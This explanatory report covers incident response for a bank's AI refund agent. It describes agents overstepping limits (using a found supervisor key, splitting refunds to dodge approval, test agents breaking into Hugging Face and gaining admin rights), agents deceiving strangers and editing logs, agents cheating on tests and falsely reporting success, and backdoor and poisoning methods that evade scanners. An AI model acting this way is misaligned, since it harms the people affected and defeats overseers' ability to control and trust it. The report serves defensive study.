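Integrity checks provide some of the clearest evidence about a model. A program calculates a hash, a short string of characters, from the contents of a file. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model file will, in practice, always produce a different hash. If the developer publishes the hash and signs it with a private cryptographic key, the bank can check that the hash came from the holder of that key and that its own file matches the one the developer released.

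The comparison only works if the reference hashes are trustworthy. An attacker who could replace both the model and an unsigned list of hashes could make them match. The bank should therefore keep the list away from the machines that run the agent. It should also confirm that the service loaded the same file the bank checked.

The bank needs records for the weights and the other files that come with a model, and for its own prompts, tools and policy pages. A model often comes with a template that puts each conversation into the format the model requires, and Matsuoka notes that changes to such files can alter prompts without changing the weights. If the bank rents the model, it usually can't calculate the hash of the weights and has to rely on the supplier's checks. Legal 500 warns that a supplier's contract may not mention forensic cooperation, so the bank should negotiate this access in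 advance.

A matching hash shows that a model file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but the model may already have learned a harmful behaviour by then. A developer could unknowingly train a model on documents an attacker had planted, sign it and deliver it intact, and it would pass every integrity check.

### Backdoors that exist before release

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to create one. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after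 a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data was enough to compromise models of every size tested, but 100 was not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker would therefore not need to control a large share of the web pages a developer collects.

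Gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a more complicated one, such as issuing refunds to a particular person, would need more documents, or whether the backdoors survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The result gives the bank good reason to ask how a supplier screens its data, but it does not show that any commercial model has a backdoor.

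A dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model performs well on the bank's test data, but the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

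They prove two results about such backdoors. The first applies when the bank can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. In that case, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ without the key. The second applies even when the bank can inspect the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simpler kinds of model, including neural networks with one hidden layer. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Finding the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that the proof assumes are too hard for any efficient method.

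The second result rules out any general promise that enough inspection will reveal every backdoor. It does not cover large language models, so inspecting the refund agent's weights may still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest other defences, such as having the customer supply the random numbers for training. That helps when the supplier only runs an agreed training procedure, but much less when the supplier also designs it.

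*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can do with poisoned data alone. It considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers. A defender with the training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. For example, if the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy has an overall error rate of no more than 5%.

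Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. The result does not contradict the 2022 proof, because the trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof uses the random numbers, which an attacker cannot do by poisoning labels. The result is also of limited help in the first hours of an incident, because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that do and do not activate the backdoor, and a bank that only suspects a backdoor has no examples of triggers. Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing the rule and does not show that a defender can detect a backdoor.

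### What backdoor scanners can find

Scanners try to find a backdoor without such examples. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on the problem for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares the two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's numerical weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach but needs much more computation. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because the number of possible inputs is so large.

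Microsoft's scanner reduces that search. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, models with backdoors tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects its output under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
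2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It tests each string for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output and a pattern in which the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner was effective on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token, or fragment of text, from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to reconstruct, and the scanner may miss other types completely. It also needs the model's files, so the bank could not use it on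 a model it reaches only through a supplier's interface.

The scanner may be particularly weak against triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the complete scanner, so it doesn't measure the scanner's failure rate, but it suggests that a model can have a backdoor without readily repeating the examples that created it.

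*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark on which some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoor. The searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training without a planted trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, which could give responders something specific to test.

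If a scanner flags a model, the bank should classify the model's weights as "suspected". If the scanner also produces a phrase that reliably makes the refund agent pay a particular account, the bank has much stronger evidence. Even then, the phrase may not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers can exploit these "natural" trojans in the same way as planted ones. Without evidence that someone planted or used the shortcut, the bank has found a dangerous flaw but has not confirmed a compromise. It should stop the agent from issuing refunds in either case.

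If the bank confirms a backdoor, it should replace the model instead of trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that a model is completely clean afterwards. Rebuilding from a clean copy is therefore safer, provided the bank has one from before the poisoning.

The bank should not assume the model is clean because a scan finds nothing, especially if it has other reasons for suspicion. It can still limit what an undiscovered backdoor could do. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor may stay harmless if the surrounding software gives the model no authority to act on it. For example, if the payment system caps refunds at the original charge, the cap applies whatever trigger phrase an attacker uses.

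## Unauthorised action without an attacker

Suppose the bank owes a customer $40 and the refund tool is down. The agent finds a supervisor's key in an old settings file, uses it to enter the payment system directly, and pays her. The customer receives the right amount within seconds, so the service is correct. Staff find no hidden instructions in the conversation or the policy pages, and no outsider has used the key, but nobody at the bank authorised what the agent did.

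NIST, NSA and CISA call this kind of event a control incident. They published their definition on 16 October 2026 for AI developers and testers, and say only that their practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. The bank can use the definition but has to fill in some gaps.

### The definition, word by word

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's limits. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, and they either define the task or preserve people's ability to oversee it. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

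"Significant" has no threshold. The agencies say severity depends on factors such as the actions and their effect on internal or external systems, but they leave a scoring scheme to future work. The bank shouldn't set its own threshold by money alone. It owed the $40, so the payment caused no loss, but an agent that will use any credential it finds could do much more than pay refunds. The bank could count an incident as significant whenever the agent uses a credential that the bank did not issue to it, whatever the amount.

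An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The test applies to the action, not the goal. The bank had told its agent to pay refunds, but nobody had told it to use the supervisor's key. Customers are harder to place, because most are neither operators nor adversaries. If an honest customer says "try another way" and the agent uses the key, the action is still uninstructed on the plain wording, which seems right because the customer had no authority to allow it.

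An explicit limit is written down or built into the software, as when a tool refuses refunds above $200. An implicit limit follows from the task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. The bank had no rule about keys in old settings files because nobody had thought of it. If only explicit limits counted, the agent would be allowed to do anything its designers had failed to imagine. But staff can argue for hours about what an implicit limit was. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies therefore ask operators to give agents clear instructions about the task and its restrictions, and to define each agent's intended scope of actions.

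An agent can break the limits on its task without breaking the limits that protect oversight, and vice versa. If it changes a customer's address when she asked only for a refund, it has gone outside its task. An agent undermines oversight when it splits a $600 refund into three payments of $200 so that no person has to approve it. This is more serious than the address change, even if the bank owed the full $600, because the bank relies on those approvals to catch other mistakes.

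The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. If the refund agent broke into the mortgage system, the refund team would have a control incident and the mortgage team a cybersecurity incident.

### Near-misses and planted instructions

A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent had tried the supervisor's key and the payment system had refused it, the bank would have had a near-miss, because the limit held. The bank would have had an incident, even with the key refused, if the agent had entered a forbidden folder to get it, because the agent would already have crossed another limit.

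The bank can count near-misses only if it records them, and a log of completed payments would not show the refused attempt. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the guidance says operators should record actions that an agent tried and the system rejected. Eurasia Review proposes that organisations in different countries report near-misses in a common form covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

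A footnote excludes prompt injections and also treats the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* takes the question to be whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The security executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that agents might harm. An affected organisation suffers the same damage whether or not a prompt injection caused it. The distinction is more useful to the agent's operator, because removing a planted page fixes an injection but not an agent that broke the rules unprompted.

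The word "intentionally" also affects what counts as a control incident. An ordinary customer could accidentally trigger one of the false shortcuts that models learn in training. The result could count as a control incident because nobody intentionally directed it, but it would not if an attacker had exploited the same shortcut.

An attacker and the agent's own behaviour can both contribute to an event. Suppose an attacker plants a page instructing the agent to overpay one shop's customers. The refund tool blocks the overpayment, and the agent then uses the supervisor's key, which the page never mentioned. The attacker directed the overpayment but arguably not the use of the key. The bank should record both causes, because deleting the page will not stop the agent from using keys it finds.

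### From one breached limit to control that nobody can regain

"Loss of control" usually means something much worse than a control incident. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

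| Definition | What must have happened | The supervisor's key |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An agent undermined a limit by a significant uninstructed action | Qualifies |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight failed, with potentially catastrophic consequences | Oversight failed, but a correct $40 refund is no catastrophe |
| Gruetzemacher | Nobody controls the system, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Does not qualify, because the bank can revoke the key in minutes |

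The control incident is the easiest of the three to use in the first hour, because a responder can compare an agent's action with a limit. The responder may learn how hard it is to regain control only by trying, and judging an incident "potentially catastrophic" requires a forecast. The bank should therefore declare a control incident when an agent crosses a limit, and treat loss of control as a possible escalation. There is no agreed point at which one becomes the other. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and Gruetzemacher notes that the definition is also unsettled and that other frameworks use broader ones.

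The word "adversarial" can be ambiguous in an incident log, because it could mean that an attacker directed the AI or that the AI acted without anyone's orders. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, a loss of control is adversarial when the AI itself works against human control, and accidental when it has structural causes, such as agents that interact too fast for people to step in. In the US guidance, an adversarial source is someone else who directs the agent.

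Gruetzemacher separates the two types because they need different containment. Automatic circuit breakers suit the accidental type, because breaking the links between the systems stops the problem. An AI that resists control may adapt, leave dormant copies behind or start again when the measures are relaxed, so Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of escalating steps. The most drastic include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure.

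### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

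| Limit | What followed |
|---|---|
| No open internet access | Agents first got online in May, during training, and did so again on 8 July |
| No contact between agents on separate tasks | Agents built a shared message board and pooled their discoveries |
| Work only on the assigned test | Agents took credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face |
| No administrator rights over OpenAI's research systems | Agents gained them on one research cluster by 19 July |

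OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, so it is less obvious here than in the bank case that their actions were uninstructed. But the company had set them a test problem and had not directed them at another company's servers. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was an unrelated outside service and that the attack was arguably unauthorised. The events were a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, except that the intruders were AI agents.

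Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Oversight clearly failed to constrain the agents, but people could disagree about how close the consequences came to catastrophe. The narrower definition doesn't fit because OpenAI regained control. It stopped the test runs and, according to its 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026), deactivated the research model. The incident also led the company to pause one kind of training on its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold in late August.

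The events before July are a better test of the definition. An agent reached the internet on 26 May. This was already a control incident under the agencies' later wording, although it had harmed nobody outside. An internal team noticed the internet access and the message-board activity that month. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents brought down a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials, closed one route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. These repairs were sensible, but they did not change the agents. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had returned to the internet and set up a new board. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days.

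### Ten runs out of 122

In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) case, the agents crossed limits that nobody had written down. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

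No agent escaped from its test environment, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The limit was only implicit, but it is easy to defend, because a human tester given an internet connection to download tools would not assume that this included permission to deceive strangers.

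In some runs, a faulty prompt from AISI led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The prompt gave the agent a reason to cross the limit but did not direct it to invent false identities. In other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. AISI also cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. Responders do not need to know this to apply the definition, which depends on who directed an action and not on what the agent believed.

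A case is harder to classify when the operator has given the agent false information. TechRadar describes tests in which Anthropic's models were told they were in an offline simulation, although a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Suppose an operator tells an agent to attack a machine and wrongly assures it that the machine is simulated. The operator has then directed a real attack by mistake. The victim has a cybersecurity incident, but it is doubtful whether the agent has caused a control incident, because it did what the operator asked.

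The 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that figure would be misleading as a failure rate because the results differed between models and the runs weren't independent. AISI attributes 17 of the actions, in 9 of 43 runs, to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two, in 1 of 35 runs, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 runs with other models had none. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that it had left online. The figures are even less informative about commercial products, which normally have the filters that AISI had switched off.

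### Acting before anyone knows the cause

During an incident, responders may be unable to tell whether someone directed the agent. An expert at BeyondTrust raises this objection in an article that Lebanon24 summarises. The expert argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown at the time, and that the investigator has only an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. In that record, a misled agent looks like a hijacked service account that works faster. BeyondTrust sells identity security and sponsored the article, but NIST's workshop identified gaps in monitoring for unauthorised actions by agents as well as for prompt injections, according to ExecutiveGov.

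The usual reply is that responders need to know the cause for investigation and reporting, but can start containment without knowing it. Hugging Face's experience supports this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The company did not then know which model was behind the intrusion and assumed that an attacker was using it. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the intrusion until 20 July, and Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems by the time the two companies spoke.

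AISI also acted before it had finished analysing the agents' behaviour. Its monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. They were still working on the analysis when the report came out.

OpenAI's July repairs show the limit of the reply. The security team could safely fix the service without understanding what the agents were doing, but it needed a better explanation before letting them run again. A wrong guess about the cause can also make containment too narrow. If the bank assumes a prompt injection, it may block one policy page and leave the agent able to use the supervisor's key. If it assumes the agent acted alone, it may replace the agent and let the new one read the same planted page. The bank's first steps therefore have to cover both possibilities.

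| | If an attacker directed the agent | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Suspend every key the agent can use, stop it reading outside text, copy the logs | The same |
| Investigation | Find the planted text, who wrote it and which other agents read it | Find out how the task, the permissions and the model led to the action |
| Repair | Remove the text and close the route it took | Restrict the agent's access, correct its task or change the model |
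| Report | A cybersecurity incident | A control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident if the agent broke into a system |

Investigators need records that the agent could not write to. The AISI agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public. The executive in TechRadar therefore recommends relying on logs from the systems that an agent acts on, and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim. For the bank, this means relying on the payment system's log.

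For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer need to know why an agent crossed a limit, or even be certain that it did, before they stop it.

Reporting should also start early, before the cause is known. The bank can report "unauthorised payments by the agent, direction unknown" and correct the entry later, but it still has to finish the investigation. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. Without those details, another bank using the same model could not tell whether its own agent might do the same.

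### One conversation, one model or a group

The agencies' definition covers the occurrence itself, but the bank still has to decide which agents to stop trusting afterwards. The bank may have one conversation in which an agent misbehaved, thousands of other conversations running on the same model, and several agents that read each other's notes. AISI's experience suggests that stopping only the agent that acted may not be enough, because later agents picked up what the first had left behind.

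The message board at OpenAI connected far more agents, about 1,200 in separate test environments between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

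The term "uninstructed" is again awkward here, because the action followed a "GO" message from another agent. That agent was not the operator, and it was hardly an outside adversary. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so it is sensible to apply it to the group as a whole. Nobody outside the group directed it, so its actions were uninstructed even though its members gave each other orders.

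It is less clear how much the agents corrupted one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

Experiments can separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code specially to pass that test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In some conditions, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually marked "accepted" or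 "rejected".

When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A bank that tested only a single agent could therefore approve a model that would usually cheat in a team where another agent's cheating had been accepted.

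The operator's wording also had a large effect. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would mark code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. The sentence didn't tell the agents to cheat, so the cheating was still uninstructed, but an investigator who looked only at the model would have missed much of the cause.

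The model also mattered. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 9% cheated without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% with one. The same change took gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, as Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

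Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid has not tested whether deleting the cheat would work better. The bank should probably still delete such entries from whatever its agents read, and keep a copy as evidence.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid chose only the original cheater in each network, so this comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments that changed only the record. Warnings from honest agents limited cheating to 12% of agents after three further rounds, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

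How long the effect lasts affects what the bank should shut down. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the comparison group's 32%. Ending a conversation may therefore remove most of the influence, as long as the new agent doesn't go back to the same record.

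All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages would not carry over to refunds. The bank can still use the pattern to decide how widely to apply a state.

| Apply the state to | When |
|---|---|
| One conversation | One agent crossed a limit and left nothing that other agents could read |
| A group of agents | They share a memory, record or message channel that the agent wrote to |
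| A model version | Agents with no such connection cross the same limit |

Suppose one refund agent learns that the duplicate check lets a second payment through if the request says "fee reversal", and saves this as a tip in the shared memory. The bank should delete the tip and stop refunds by every agent that can read the memory, including those that have not yet used the tip. It can then give new agents the same task with an empty memory, in a test system that pays out no money. If they also discover the workaround, the bank should withdraw that model version from refunds.

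## Turning a definition into a measurable threshold

The bank needs figures as well as a definition to declare that the agent has failed. Staff see only a sample of the agent's decisions, and even an agent that is working properly makes some mistakes, so the bank has to decide how many mistakes count as failure. To make failure measurable, it must choose four things.

| Choice | For the refund agent |
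|---|---|
| Indicator: what to count | Serious errors in graded refund decisions, such as a payment with no matching charge |
| Threshold: how much is too much | 5% of graded cases, against a normal 2% |
| Window: how much evidence to collect | As many cases as the test needs, up to 1,000 |
| Tolerated mistakes | A 1% chance of calling a normal agent failed, and a 5% chance of calling a failed agent normal |

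Staff grade only refund requests that need some judgement, so the normal rate is higher than the 0.5% of wrong answers across all conversations.

The indicator should come from the bank's records, not from the agent's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined thousands of runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service tasks. Agents reported success in 3% to 48% of failed runs, depending on the domain, and language models acting as judges were poor at detecting these false reports. When an agent says a refund is on its way, a grader therefore has to check the ledger to confirm it.

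The bank will not find its threshold in a standard. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three NIST workshops held in 2025, and reported a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods. Workshop participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They also asked how often to monitor, and one was unclear about the plan after someone detects an anomaly. The NIST report does not propose figures to fill these gaps.

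### Grading one case at a time

The bank can grade cases one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using the sequential probability ratio test from Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test compares how well two error rates, here 2% and 5%, explain the grades so far. A badly broken agent often makes enough errors early on that staff can stop sooner than if they had to grade a fixed batch.

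1. A serious error is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 times as likely from a failed agent as from a normal one. Staff add the natural logarithm of 2.5, which is 0.916, to a running score.
2. A correct case is 0.95/0.98 = 0.969 times as likely from a failed agent, so staff subtract 0.031.
3. They declare failure when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55. At that point the grades are 95 times as likely to have come from a failed agent.
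4. They declare the agent normal when the score falls to ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99.
5. Between those limits, they grade another case.

The limits depend only on the two mistakes the bank will tolerate. One run might go like this:

| Cases graded | Serious errors | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.68 | Continue |
| 200 | 10 | 3.26 | Continue |
| 240 | 13 | 4.85 | Failed |

If the agent has failed, each case adds an average of 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 = 0.0163 to the score. The test ends at 4.55 in 95% of such runs and at −2.99 in the rest, an average of 4.18, so a decision takes about 4.18/0.0163 = 257 cases. If the agent is normal, the score falls by an average of 0.0121 per case and a decision takes about 240 cases. The true averages are somewhat higher because these calculations ignore the small amount by which the last case overshoots a limit. A fixed batch with the same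 error rates would need between 500 and 600 cases. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average.

An agent between the two rates is the hardest to judge. At 3.3%, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall. A decision would take about 480 cases on average, and the bank would declare failure in about 40% of such tests. The bank therefore needs the limit of 1,000 cases and a rule for tests that reach it. A sensible rule would be to declare the agent "degraded".

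The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Five serious errors in a row are enough to declare failure, and one customer repeating the same awkward request could cause all five. The bank can reduce the problem by grading only one case per customer. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more general remedy for streams of conversations, testing for a change in how each result depends on the ones before it.

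### Watching an agent that may fail later

Wald's test suits an agent that is either normal or failed for the whole test. A deployed agent may work well for a month and then fail, and the bank wants to know soon after it happens.

Repeating an ordinary test every day would produce too many false alarms. If each test independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Leong (2026) makes the same point about checks on sliding windows of data in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. A rule that limits false alarms in each window separately does not guarantee that limit over a long period of monitoring.

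Keeping one score running indefinitely has the opposite fault. After 10,000 cases from a normal agent, the score would be about −121. If the agent then failed, it would take about 7,500 more cases just to bring the score back to zero. Staff who grade 20 cases an hour over a twelve-hour day would need a month to grade that many.

CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. After each case, the bank adds 0.916 to the score or subtracts 0.031, then sets any negative result to zero. A long good record therefore can't build up a negative score that would offset later failures. The bank raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

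CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, so the bank chooses h based on how often it can accept one. Under a standard approximation, false alarms are on average (eʰ − h − 1)/0.0121 cases apart, and a failure takes on average (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/0.0163 cases to detect.

| Threshold h | Between false alarms | To detect a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.55 | 7,400 cases, or a month | 219 cases, or 0.9 days |
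| 6.91 | 82,000 cases, or 11 months | 363 cases, or 1.5 days |
| 9.21 | 823,000 cases, or 9 years | 504 cases, or 2.1 days |

Each time false alarms are made roughly ten times rarer, detection takes only about 140 more cases. How rare to make them depends on what a false alarm and a day's delay would cost the bank. At the same false alarm rate, a CUSUM tuned to a particular size of change detects that change faster than one tuned to another size, according to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026). An agent that jumps from 2% to 30% will trigger the alarm quickly whatever the tuning, but one that creeps up to 3% may not trigger it for a long time.

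If the chart assumes a normal error rate of 2% but the agent's true rate is 2.5%, false alarms at the lowest threshold come about every ten days instead of every month. The bank should therefore estimate the rate from several thousand graded cases before it relies on the chart. iTeh's *Control charts* describes an ISO standard with decision rules for CUSUM, but those rules are general-purpose, so the bank still has to decide what a serious error is.

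Some newer methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. If the agent is normal, the ratio behind Wald's score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This limit holds even if staff check the ratio after every case and stop whenever they like. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a bound of this kind that does not require independent cases. It holds as long as the chance of an error, given everything that happened earlier, never exceeds the reference rate.

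The guarantee holds only if the reference rate is correct. Leong used one such test but had to estimate the reference value from data, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. A score without a floor also reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. The bank could restart the test every month and accept a new 1% risk each time, or it could use CUSUM for daily monitoring and keep the stricter test for decisions it cannot easily reverse.

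### Waiting for the grades

None of these tests can count an error until somebody has identified it. Suppose staff need three days to establish whether a refund was right, because they wait for the shop's records. A test that needs 219 cases then gives its result about four days after the agent fails, and a better statistical method can shorten only the last day. If the agent decides 1,000 such requests a day, the rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 5% adds about 120 errors in that time.

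Declaring the agent normal again takes just as long. If engineers repair it on Monday, the grades that arrive on Tuesday are still for decisions it made before the repair. Staff should record when the agent made each decision and test the repaired agent only on decisions made after the repair.

Late grades can also bias the count. A customer whose refund is too small complains the same afternoon, while one whose refund is too large may never mention it. If staff enter errors as complaints arrive but confirm correct refunds a week later, the early error rate will look much too high. The bank can avoid this by choosing cases at random and scoring each day's cases only after grading nearly all of them.

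The correct labels needed to grade deployed systems are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to one paper that Rao and colleagues cite. The bank has the advantage of a ledger, so it can check within minutes that a charge exists and that a refund does not exceed it. It can keep the slower grading for questions of judgement.

### Alarms that need no grades

Drift detectors avoid the delay by monitoring a system's inputs or outputs for changes, rather than checking whether its answers are right. Recent experiments give the bank reasons to use them cautiously.

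*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset with no drift. It varied how many records arrived each day and used the usual alarm level of 0.2 for the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring that compares two histograms.

| Records a day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
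| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

This index would probably raise no alarm when applied to all 5,000 of the bank's daily conversations, but it might raise a false alarm every day when applied only to the 50 customers a day who write in Portuguese. Another common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave false alarms on less than one day every two months at every sample size and detected up to 90% of days with drift. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables list the same counts with and without them.

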